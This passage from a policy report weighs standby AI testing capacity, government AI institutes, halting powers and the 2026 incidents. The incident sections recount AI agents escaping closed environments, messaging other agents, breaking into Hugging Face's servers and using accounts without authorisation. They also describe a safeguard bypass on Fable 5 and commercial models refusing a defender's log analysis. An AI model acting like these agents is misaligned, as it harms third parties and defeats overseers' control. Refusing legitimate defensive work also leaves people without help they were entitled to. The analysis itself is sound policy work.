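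Losses seem to be smaller at work. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* pooled 111 results and found an average loss of 0.38, with no clear straight-line relationship between loss and time. Decay was worst for tasks with moderate mental demands and few physical ones, which again resemble office work more than firefighting.

A much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), drew on 457 reports. People who stopped practising lost half their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. The review covers procedures that involve some physical movement, so it is an imperfect guide to AI testing. But if testers lose accuracy at a similar rate, a yearly exercise is too infrequent for reservists who do unrelated work in between.

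### Government AI bodies

An AI testing institute's capacity consists mostly of staff, their skills and a mandate, rather than equipment that can expire. All three have been unstable in the United States. CAISI has been renamed twice since mid-2025 and has had a rapid turnover of leaders. In November 2025 CNAS recommended making it the lead agency on AI risks and funding it properly. The stockpile's transfer in 2018 suggests what could go wrong if CAISI's senior officials move to the White House. Even if the White House uses them well, somebody has to make sure that the remaining staff can still run a test and know whom to call with the result.

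No statute protects the centre, so a commerce secretary can change its purpose without a vote in Congress. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Trahan and Obernolte published a draft bill that would put the centre into law and authorise $100 million a year for it in fiscal years 2027 to 2029 (FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). That is a large sum for a body that started with up to $10 million from Congress in 2024. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money through its usual budget bills. The draft was still not law when the first of the three fiscal years began on 1 October 2026.

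Britain has spent more on its institute and changed the mandate less abruptly. The government set up a taskforce in 2023 with an initial £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute later that year. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The staff and much of the technical work carried over. Ministers created this institute without a statute too, so a later government could narrow its work further or close it.

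The European Union's AI Office has firmer legal support, because the AI Act gives the European Commission duties that a new commissioner cannot drop. When the Commission launched the office in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including technologists, lawyers and economists. A legal mandate protects the office from sudden changes of purpose, but it doesn't keep engineers from leaving, and the definitions in the law can go out of date. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can amend that threshold without new legislation, so it is easier to update than the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, which officials could only raise.

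### Why AI capacity may age faster than masks

A mask made in 2020 works against a virus that appears in 2024, but officials may learn almost nothing about the AI models of 2026 from a test that challenged those of 2024, because every new model passes it. Testers also have to learn new ways of getting around safeguards, and agents that act for hours need different tests from chatbots that answer questions.

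Keeping staff is also harder for a testing team than for a stockpile, whose managers get fewer outside offers. The companies whose models the team examines are the employers most eager to hire its members, and they can pay far more than a ministry.

This decay is also hard to see because an old test suite still produces neat results. A team could report for a year that new models are no more dangerous than the last ones, when its tests can no longer detect a difference between them.

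Suppose an idle testing team loses half its readiness every year, which is a guess but not an extreme one. Its readiness would average 28 per cent over five years, too low to break even in the decision tree. If the government renewed the team's tests, training and contacts every year, the average would be 72 per cent, slightly above the figure used in the tree. AI testers can practise far more often than vaccine plant workers, because companies release new models every few months.

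### Why holding costs get cut

A minister who cuts a standby programme can announce the saving the same day, but the loss stays hidden until an emergency, when someone else may hold the office. In California, members of both parties supported the cut to the mobile hospitals. In 2020, neither former governor Brown nor his successor's administration would defend it on the record, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

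Standby programmes also compete for money with services that people use every day. While the American stockpile belonged to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, its managers felt unable to ask for more money because the agency would have had to cut its other health programmes. The stockpile therefore lost out every year, whether or not anyone doubted that masks were useful.

Instead, money arrives after the crisis. Congress allocated $6.1 billion in Covid relief for stockpile supplies in 2020 and 2021, more than four times as much per year as the nearly $5 billion for its other supplies over the seven years from 2015 (Healthcare Dive). Most of the ordinary money went on anthrax and smallpox (HSToday's *GAO*), which left less than half for masks and everything else. Congress had also provided one-off money for the 2009 flu and for Ebola in 2014. Tom Frieden, a former head of the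 disease control agency, told Congress in 2020 that such payments were only a temporary fix. The money is spent when everybody else is buying, and it doesn't pay the staff who will look after the supplies five years later.

AI budgets could easily follow the same pattern. A serious incident would bring money for hiring just when companies also wanted more security experts. After a few quiet years, the new team would look extravagant.

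### Slowing the decay

Regular use has the best evidence behind it. It keeps skills fresh, reveals broken equipment and produces results that a finance ministry can use to justify the spending. But permission to do regular work is not enough. The American vaccine plants were allowed to make commercial products between pandemics but could not attract enough customers. To keep its AI testers in practice, a government should therefore guarantee them a steady supply of models. It should also decide in advance which routine work they will drop in an emergency, since a fully booked team has no spare capacity.

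Scheduled exercises matter most for people who do not do the work daily, such as reservists. The skill studies support holding short sessions at least twice a year rather than a large rehearsal every three years. These sessions need not bring everyone together. Arthur et al. (2025) found that a little individual practice did much to preserve a team's performance, whereas a little team practice did not do the same for individuals. Organisers should also vary the conditions, because people seem to lose much more skill when the real task differs from the training.

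Multi-year funding protects a programme from one bad budget, though a determined legislature can still cancel it. The three years of funding in the June draft would help an agency recruit, because few experts will leave a secure job for a post funded for ten months. But three years is short for a standby capacity, and would have run out before the fifth year, when California cut its hospitals.

Private suppliers can cover some of the holding costs. The maker of California's three mobile hospitals waived a $1 million annual fee in return for the right to lease two of them to other customers, according to California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals*. Equipment that paying customers use is more likely to work, but it may be somewhere else when disaster strikes. Such contracts should set a deadline for returning the equipment, and the state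 should occasionally demand it back without warning. The government also needs enough staff to inspect what it has paid for, as Emergent's spoiled vaccines showed.

Sunset and renewal dates are most useful against outdated plans and definitions, but they have limits. The law required a yearly review of the stockpile, and officials still stopped doing it, with no immediate consequence. A sunset clause supplies a consequence, but for AI laws it might be better to let only the definitions lapse rather than the whole power. If officials failed to confirm a computing threshold on time, a lower one written into the Act could apply until they did. Companies would then press for the review too.

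## The 2026 record: which existing options were exercised

In 2026, developers and public authorities could act against a dangerous AI model without waiting for a new law. Developers could stop their training runs and hold back their models. American officials had export controls, California had a reporting law, and on 2 August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models. The year's incidents tested some of these options much harder than others.

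### The Hugging Face breach, date by date

Most of what the public knows about the breach comes from OpenAI, whose agents carried it out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the source for nearly all of these dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents, which it was not supposed to be able to do |
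| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet from a closed environment. At about this time, an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service. Staff rebuild it and the tests resume |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it begins stopping the tests |
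| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |
| 23 July | Members of Congress introduce two bills on halting dangerous models |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

OpenAI identified the victim one day after the alert and told the public the next day, a pace few governments could match. But it took 54 days from 26 May to begin stopping the tests.

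OpenAI could have stopped them without anyone else's permission and with almost no lead time, but it had no set trigger for doing so. The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, so the company fixed the service and carried on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as missing and failing to act on several warnings. OpenAI could have required testing to stop whenever an agent escaped a closed environment, until a named person had reviewed the escape. That rule would have delayed some research in May and might have prevented the breach.

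Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July doesn't seem to have alerted OpenAI either. The agents worked their way further into OpenAI's own network for three more days, until its monitoring caught them. Hugging Face had said publicly that an autonomous agent was behind the attack and had reported it to law enforcement, but it learned who was responsible only the following week, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026). Governments could require developers to check their own agents' activity whenever somebody reports an attack of this kind. Such a check would take little effort, and here it might have caught the agents three days earlier.

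Hugging Face staff wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by an attacker, but the commercial models they tried first refused, because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. Staff then ran a model that anyone can download on the company's own servers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident. Preparing a model in advance is a small example of a real option, and government testers who rely on commercial models should probably do the same.

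The known damage was modest for such a serious intrusion. The agents accessed a limited set of internal datasets and took several credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and data. OpenAI (2026) later reported that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the same incident.

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model mainly responsible, delayed some training, and asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis. But it asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. The missed signs in May and the alert on 19 July both fall outside that week, so outsiders have to rely heavily on OpenAI's account of why it took so long.

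The federal government said little at first. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment. One difficulty for any authority was how to classify the event. Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted by The Korea Times, objects to talk of a rogue AI because people at OpenAI chose to switch off the safeguards. If he is right, officials could treat OpenAI like any other company whose carelessness damages someone else's computers, without a special AI law. But laws against hacking usually require intent, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Existing law may therefore cover the company's negligence better than the break-in itself.

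### Three months before Australia heard

The Australian case went more slowly. The intrusion into the government's Medicare statistics portal happened on 18 June, but the government did not hear about it until September. For the first month, OpenAI had not yet received the alert that started its wider investigation. At least six more weeks passed during the investigation before the government heard. On 28 July OpenAI said publicly that it was finding other accounts its models had used and would continue to notify the services' owners directly.

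A duty to notify victims within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened only part of this delay. It would not have helped OpenAI find the intrusion sooner, because that depends on how well a company monitors its agents. A government that wants to learn of a breach quickly therefore has to set standards for monitoring as well as deadlines for reporting.

Publicity may partly explain why the Australian government waited longer than Hugging Face to hear from OpenAI. Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI discovered its own part in it, so staying silent would have been risky. The Australian government did not know that anything had happened. A more innocent possibility is that one statistics portal was easier to overlook in a large investigation than a break-in across dozens of servers.

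### Who suspended Fable 5, and by what right

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, according to *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, in the newsletter keepingpacenews. The Commerce Department issued an order about a day after this warning. It reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

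Commerce required a licence for foreign users of Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. It did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic could not tell foreign users apart from the rest.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, in which its Bureau of Industry and Security confidentially tells a single company that it now needs a licence for something. The letter takes effect immediately and without public consultation. The bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reports. An ordinary licence application goes to the departments of State, Defense and Energy for review.

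The legal basis looked better before anyone had seen the letter. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein thought there was at least a plausible case, writing on 15 June as Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Bloomberg published the letter the next day, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. Commerce had cited two provisions:

- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which concerns military-intelligence uses by users from particular countries, such as Russia and China. The order covered foreign nationals from everywhere and did not explain what the military use was.
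- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Even if these provisions cover the models, Commerce has to show that answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. Inside the United States, the rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreign person. Someone who uses Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code, and the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Rozenshtein adds that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which it would have had little need to do if the law already covered it.

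The government's best reply is that access can leak the technology, because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own on the answers. The essay compares this with ordinary software. Programmers can laboriously work out a program's source code from the version that users run, yet the rules on releases to foreigners do not cover that version. Legion Legaltech, a company, sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

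Whether the order was justified is a separate question. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the flaw made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic described a narrow trick that revealed minor software flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports later tests in which all eight other models tried, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same attack code. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result. But if the results are correct, suspending Fable 5 took almost nothing away from attackers, because they could have used another model instead.

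On the published evidence, this was probably a false alarm. Officials could still say that they had a day to judge a new model with a very large number of users, and that they chose a step they could reverse. They reversed it in stages, letting selected American organisations regain Mythos 5 on 26 June and ending the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. The episode led to 18 days of disruption and, by Anthropic's account, a new filter that blocks more harmless programming requests.

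The stronger complaint is about the process. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that the government had published no criteria and applied the controls selectively to a company it disliked. Lieu and Obernolte, who would sponsor the two House bills a month later, joined two colleagues in asking Commerce for its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria (Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026)). The two sponsors evidently thought they could support a power to halt models and still ask what rules governed its use.

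The order may have deterred other companies. Kessler told Congress that developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary system for early access. But a company can avoid a penalty only if it knows what would trigger one. Without criteria, its safest course is to stay on good terms with officials, which doesn't necessarily make its models safer.

### Developers' own pauses

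OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot". In Tan's model of a race, a warning shot slows the competitors only if it changes their estimate of how likely they are to deploy safely. OpenAI's behaviour over the next two months suggests its estimate fell, at least for a while.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and within days had paused other training and testing that let its most capable models use tools, the Press Trust of India reported. On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably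 kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI's decision to shelve that model is the best example of a developer using its own option early, because the evidence came from a test and no outsider had yet been harmed. The decision followed two months of bad news, when releasing a model with that flaw would have been unusually embarrassing, but publicity cannot fully explain it.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that it had found three similar incidents in its own records, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. At the end of August, it said in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

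No published trigger required any of these pauses. The best-known promise of that kind was Anthropic's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the company had dropped it in the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if one developer stops and the others don't, the main result may be that a less careful company gets to a dangerous capability first. But competition among the leading developers is close, so under the new condition Anthropic wouldn't have to pause in the most likely case. Its promise now covers only the cases where pausing would hurt it least. The episode also shows that others can't rely much on a conditional commitment if the company that made it can rewrite it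 alone. To its credit, Anthropic made the change openly, before it had to choose between keeping the promise and breaking it, so governments that had been counting on the pledge at least found out in February that they couldn't.

The summer's pauses, which suspended some training environments for a few weeks, were a far smaller sacrifice than stopping development while rivals catch up. Nobody has seen a leading developer do that, so the pauses do not show that the pledge was unnecessary.

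### Brussels and California

The European Commission's powers under the AI Act took effect 12 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate its models, and, if milder steps fail, restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

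The Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the Commission might have struggled to apply the Act to it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already a public product, so a request for information about it would have been the natural first step. Such a request goes to one company, and the Commission need not announce it, so a lack of news would be weak evidence that it had sent none.

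California's SB 53 was in force throughout. Its clause on loss of control did not cover the breach, because nobody was hurt. Another clause, on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, fits better. But it applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour, so OpenAI could have disputed whether it applied. The public cannot easily find out what OpenAI decided, because the law exempts individual reports from public-records requests, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

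Even if the breach was reportable, the value of the 15-day deadline depends on what counts as "discovering" an incident. If the clock started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face, the report was due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI had disclosed the breach publicly. If it started when a team first saw an agent reach the internet in late May, the report was due around 10 June, a month before the attack. The second reading would give officials advance warning, but it would also require developers to report events before they understood their importance, and most of those events would turn out to be trivial.

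### Speed, triggers and publicity

| Option | Trigger | Who decided | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping OpenAI's tests | None published | OpenAI | The day of the alert, 54 days after an agent first reached the internet |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | None published | OpenAI | Before the planned release |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Inadequate safeguards | Anthropic | Removed before use |
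| Export controls on Fable 5 | None published | Commerce Department | About a day |
| California's reporting duty | A "critical safety incident" | The developer, in the first instance | 15 days allowed |
| New Australian regulator | None before the breach | Cabinet, then parliament | 145 days from breach to announcement, with no law yet |

Developers stopped things within hours or days once they had understood a problem, but companies were not always faster than governments. The fastest outside intervention of the year came from a government department. Australia was slow because it had to create a new power. The number of people who have to agree seems to explain these differences better than whether they work for a company or a ministry. One official could send the export letter, and OpenAI could stop its own tests, but a parliament has to approve a new regulator.

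The Commerce Department's order was the fastest public action, and it followed no published rule. Anthropic deleted the clearest private trigger. Although this looks discouraging for anyone who favours clear triggers, the department's freedom to act without a rule is also why its order is so hard to defend, and OpenAI's staff restarted their tests in July partly because no rule prohibited it. A trigger seems most useful close to the evidence, where a junior person who sees something odd has to persuade a busy superior that it matters.

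Some of the inaction has innocent explanations. The EU's powers were only months old by December, and New York's reporting law had yet to take effect. The harm at Hugging Face was limited. OpenAI had disabled the worst model before any authority could have done so, so an order to switch it off would have achieved nothing. The case for restraint is weaker after 20 September, when another OpenAI agent escaped despite the measures the company had announced in August. An outside inspector with the right to check those measures would have been useful then.

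A less innocent explanation is that the order was political. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities, and the defence secretary celebrated the order against a company he was already fighting. If so, the order is weak evidence that officials would use the same power against a company they favour.

The cases are also far too few to estimate an exercise probability. Suppose there were five occasions in 2026 when a government could have used an existing power, and one when it did. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the exercise probability would then run from about 0.5 to 72 per cent. The decision tree's assumption of 50 per cent and its break-even value of 35 per cent both fall inside that range, so the year's record cannot show whether the programme in the tree would be worth buying.

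Even that calculation assumes that the five occasions were independent and that the list is complete. But the same few officials and two companies appear repeatedly, and Australia learned of its breach only because OpenAI reported it. If a developer found a similar breach and kept quiet, it would not be counted.

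## Stated positions: preparedness as ground shared by sceptics and the concerned

The incidents of 2026 did not settle how dangerous AI will become. A government that prepares will do so among people who expect very different futures, so it matters whether they want the same preparations. Two texts from April 2025 represent the range of opinion well.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades. A new method has to become a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to rearrange themselves around it, and each of these steps can only go so fast. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much out of electric power, because owners first had to redesign the buildings. Narayanan still called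 existential threats a valid thing to worry about in an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*.

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then accelerates dramatically. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that the scenario is purely a prediction, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies.

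Their recommendations start from the view that experts will probably never agree about AI risk, and that compromising between the opposing views won't work. Licensing the few companies able to build powerful models might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate the market, which is dangerous if AI is a normal technology. So they favour "no regret" policies, which help in either case, such as technical expertise in government, early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They group these under *resilience*, meaning steps taken before a shock to limit the damage. They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right, for example by funding research into how criminals actually use AI.

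### What the two camps agreed in writing

In July 2025, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and found none. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement with Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, which Asterisk published that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

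| Subject | What both camps accept | Where they part |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment (making AI act on human values) | Nobody has solved it, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls could hold a system far more capable than people |
| Developers | Duties to disclose safety measures, independent audits during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers | No stated difference |
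| Governments | Technical staff who can track the industry and evaluate models | No stated difference |
| Critical systems | Current AI should not control them autonomously | The *AI 2027* authors might allow it later, after rigorous proof of safety |
| Automated AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, so governments should watch for it | Whether automating research would produce such rapid progress |

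Most of the second column also appears in the list of options a government can buy, but the statement proposes no power to halt a model. The six writers agreed on how a government should gather information but hardly discussed what it should be able to do in response.

They also agreed on some forecasts, which have held up less well. All of them thought "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, would probably not arrive before 2029. The three who wrote *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. They all expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. A year later, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The forecast may still hold on a strict reading,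 because a person took part and mathematics is not laboratory science. The policy list doesn't depend on these forecasts, since auditors and government experts would be useful whether strong AGI came in 2028 or 2060.

Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, had argued that it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*. The joint statement is consistent with that, because each side accepted the same measures for its own reasons and neither moved towards the other's view of the future.

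### Why one outlay can suit both

In the decision tree, preparing was better than doing nothing when the chance of danger was above about 3.5 per cent, so people with quite different forecasts could support it. Most of the jointly agreed measures should be worth taking at a lower chance than that, because they are useful even if no catastrophe comes.

Suppose the programme in the tree also produced $1 billion of everyday benefits over its five years, perhaps because its testers helped hospitals find flaws in their software. Its value in billions of dollars would rise from 42.5p − 1.5 to 42.5p − 0.5, where p is the chance of need, and the break-even chance would fall to 1.2 per cent. With $1.5 billion of everyday benefits, the programme would break even for someone who thought there was no danger, which is roughly what a "no regret" policy means. A power to suspend models has no comparable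 everyday use, which may be why agreement on it is harder to find.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the calculation. They argue that risk probabilities for AI have no proper foundation, because there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. Break-even analysis reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since somebody still has to judge whether the risk is above or below 1.2 per cent. But Narayanan and Kapoor's own method needs similar judgements. Calling incident reporting a no-regrets policy assumes that officials will learn enough from the reports to justify the time everyone spends on them, and that nobody will misuse them.

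### A letter asking for brakes

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that society may need "the option to buy time", and that no company or country can easily slow down while its rivals keep going.

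An early copy of the letter had 1,171 signatures, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. On the first evening, Andrew Trask compared the signatures with LinkedIn staff numbers and found that about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 2026). These shares are small, but the signatories include many of the most senior researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request, so their employees risked little by signing.

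The letter requests tools to slow AI development but leaves open whether anyone should use them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, said they were for slowing AI "if it ever becomes necessary", and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stressed that the text doesn't call for a pause. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, missed this distinction and wrote that the staff had urged the government to slow development. This misreading may lead legislators who oppose a slowdown to reject the tools as well.

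The signatories' comments show that people with very different views can want the same capacity. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants companies and countries to coordinate a slowdown. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon urgently want one, or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* quotes Dawn Song of Meta making a similar argument, that nobody can reliably build such capabilities during a crisis.

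The letter doesn't say what the tools would be. Mowshowitz mentions one candidate from MIRI, whose research found that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the developer reports enough about how it ran them. An inspector could then repeat part of a computation and check the result against the developer's account. Rivals would still have to agree to slow down, but this, like the attestation features proposed for chips, would help them verify the agreement.

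### What the public wants

American polls from autumn 2026 show that the public is more worried about AI than the government is. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a September AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) adds that 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". About three quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

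CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely. People generally wanted to slow it down, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. If the US government slowed only its own companies, it would disappoint people who want to outpace China. An agreement to slow both countries, which is close to what the letter asks for, could satisfy both wishes.

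El Balad's *استطلاع* reports a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86 per cent of respondents supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. In the same poll, 30 per cent wanted to pause development of powerful AI systems until someone could assess their safety, and 47 per cent wanted to slow it for the same reason. Another 14 per cent preferred the current pace, and 5 per cent wanted a faster one.

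On these figures, more than three quarters of Americans want to go further than the letter. But the pollsters did not ask whether people would pay now for preparations that may go unused. Hardly anyone will tell a pollster that human control is unimportant, and in the Quinnipiac question about standards, the cost falls on companies, not taxpayers. Pollsters could test support for preparedness better by naming a price and telling respondents that the money will probably achieve nothing.

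The polls also give little guidance on who should hold new powers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI.

There is less evidence about expert opinion. The six writers were willing to work together and the 1,324 employees chose to sign a letter, so neither group is a random sample. They show that people with opposing views can support the same preparations, but not how many do.

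### Where the agreement ends

The two camps would watch for different triggers. In *AI 2027*, the danger could begin inside a laboratory, when AI systems automate research. Narayanan and Kapoor think both harms and benefits come mainly from deployment, so a sudden advance in the laboratory would not by itself justify drastic action. They concede, in a passage quoted in the joint statement, that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement occurs, meaning that AI systems improve AI systems in a continuing loop. Such a loop could trigger at least a serious review, if the two sides could agree how to recognise it. They are working together on measurements that would show which side's forecast is coming true.

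According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI published figures in November 2026 on how its models' perplexity had improved during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and suggested using this measurement to pace development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. A regulator could track it over time, but it misses whatever a model learns in later training, and companies could raise or lower their figures by choosing different text. Narayanan and Kapoor would also ask how it relates to real work, as they do of most benchmarks.

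The disagreement about who should hold power is deeper. In a 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan describe three features that make an intervention "extraordinary" and therefore harder to justify: acting on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, burdening people not directly responsible for that harm, and bypassing normal lawmaking. They wrote before the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5, which arguably had all three. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model would have the first two but not the third, since Congress would have to grant it through an ordinary law. A duty to report incidents has almost none of these features. Kapoor and Narayanan also place voluntary testing before release among the less extraordinary interventions.

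Their practical objection to restricting the most advanced models is that freely downloadable ones are only months behind. If restriction delays access by a few months at most, they would rather work on protecting hospitals, schools and power grids, and on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Supporters of the letter could answer that a few months may be very valuable if AI research is about to accelerate. That reply depends on the forecast the two camps dispute, so it won't persuade someone who expects change to take decades.

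One side's preparation undermines the other's most directly in the case of open models. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour releasing them, because defenders can use them and no single company then controls the technology. They admit that releasing them could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a change of course would affect only later releases.

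People who agree on a measure don't necessarily agree on its budget either. Under the tree's assumptions, someone who puts the danger at 4 per cent should pay up to $1.2 billion for the programme, and someone who puts it at 10 per cent up to $3.75 billion. Both would support it at $1 billion, but they would disagree about any budget between $1.2 billion and $3.75 billion.

### Too late, too much, or too convenient

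People who think strict rules are already overdue can see preparation as postponement. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, wanted an immediate pause on frontier research until developers could show it was safe, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, Nate Soares of MIRI welcomed the July letter as progress but called it "softpedaling" and said it should have asked for the option to *stop* before automated research gets out of control. He added that if engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz largely shares his fears but thinks many signatories would not have signed if the letter had used the word "stop".

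Bullock replies that someone who wants strict rules should still prefer preparing to the status quo, which is true unless preparing makes the rules less likely. In the tree, someone who puts the danger at 20 per cent values strict rules at $14 billion and preparing at $7 billion. Even if preparing meant abandoning the rules entirely, it would be the better choice unless the rules had more than a 50 per cent chance of passing. For someone who puts the danger at 50 per cent, that threshold falls to about 40 per cent. The chance in Congress in 2026 was surely lower than either threshold. The objection would be a good one, though, in a legislature about to pass strict rules.

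Sceptics have the opposite fear, that preparing will lead to unnecessary rules. Bullock describes the libertarian version as handing the government a hammer and hoping that it doesn't start imagining nails. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about a slope from mild controls to licences for research, and ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop. That request is reasonable, and a legislature could partly meet it by funding testers and reporting separately from any power to suspend models. The two fears can't both be right about the same programme in the same legislature, because campaigners expect it to make strict rules less likely and sceptics expect it to make them more so.

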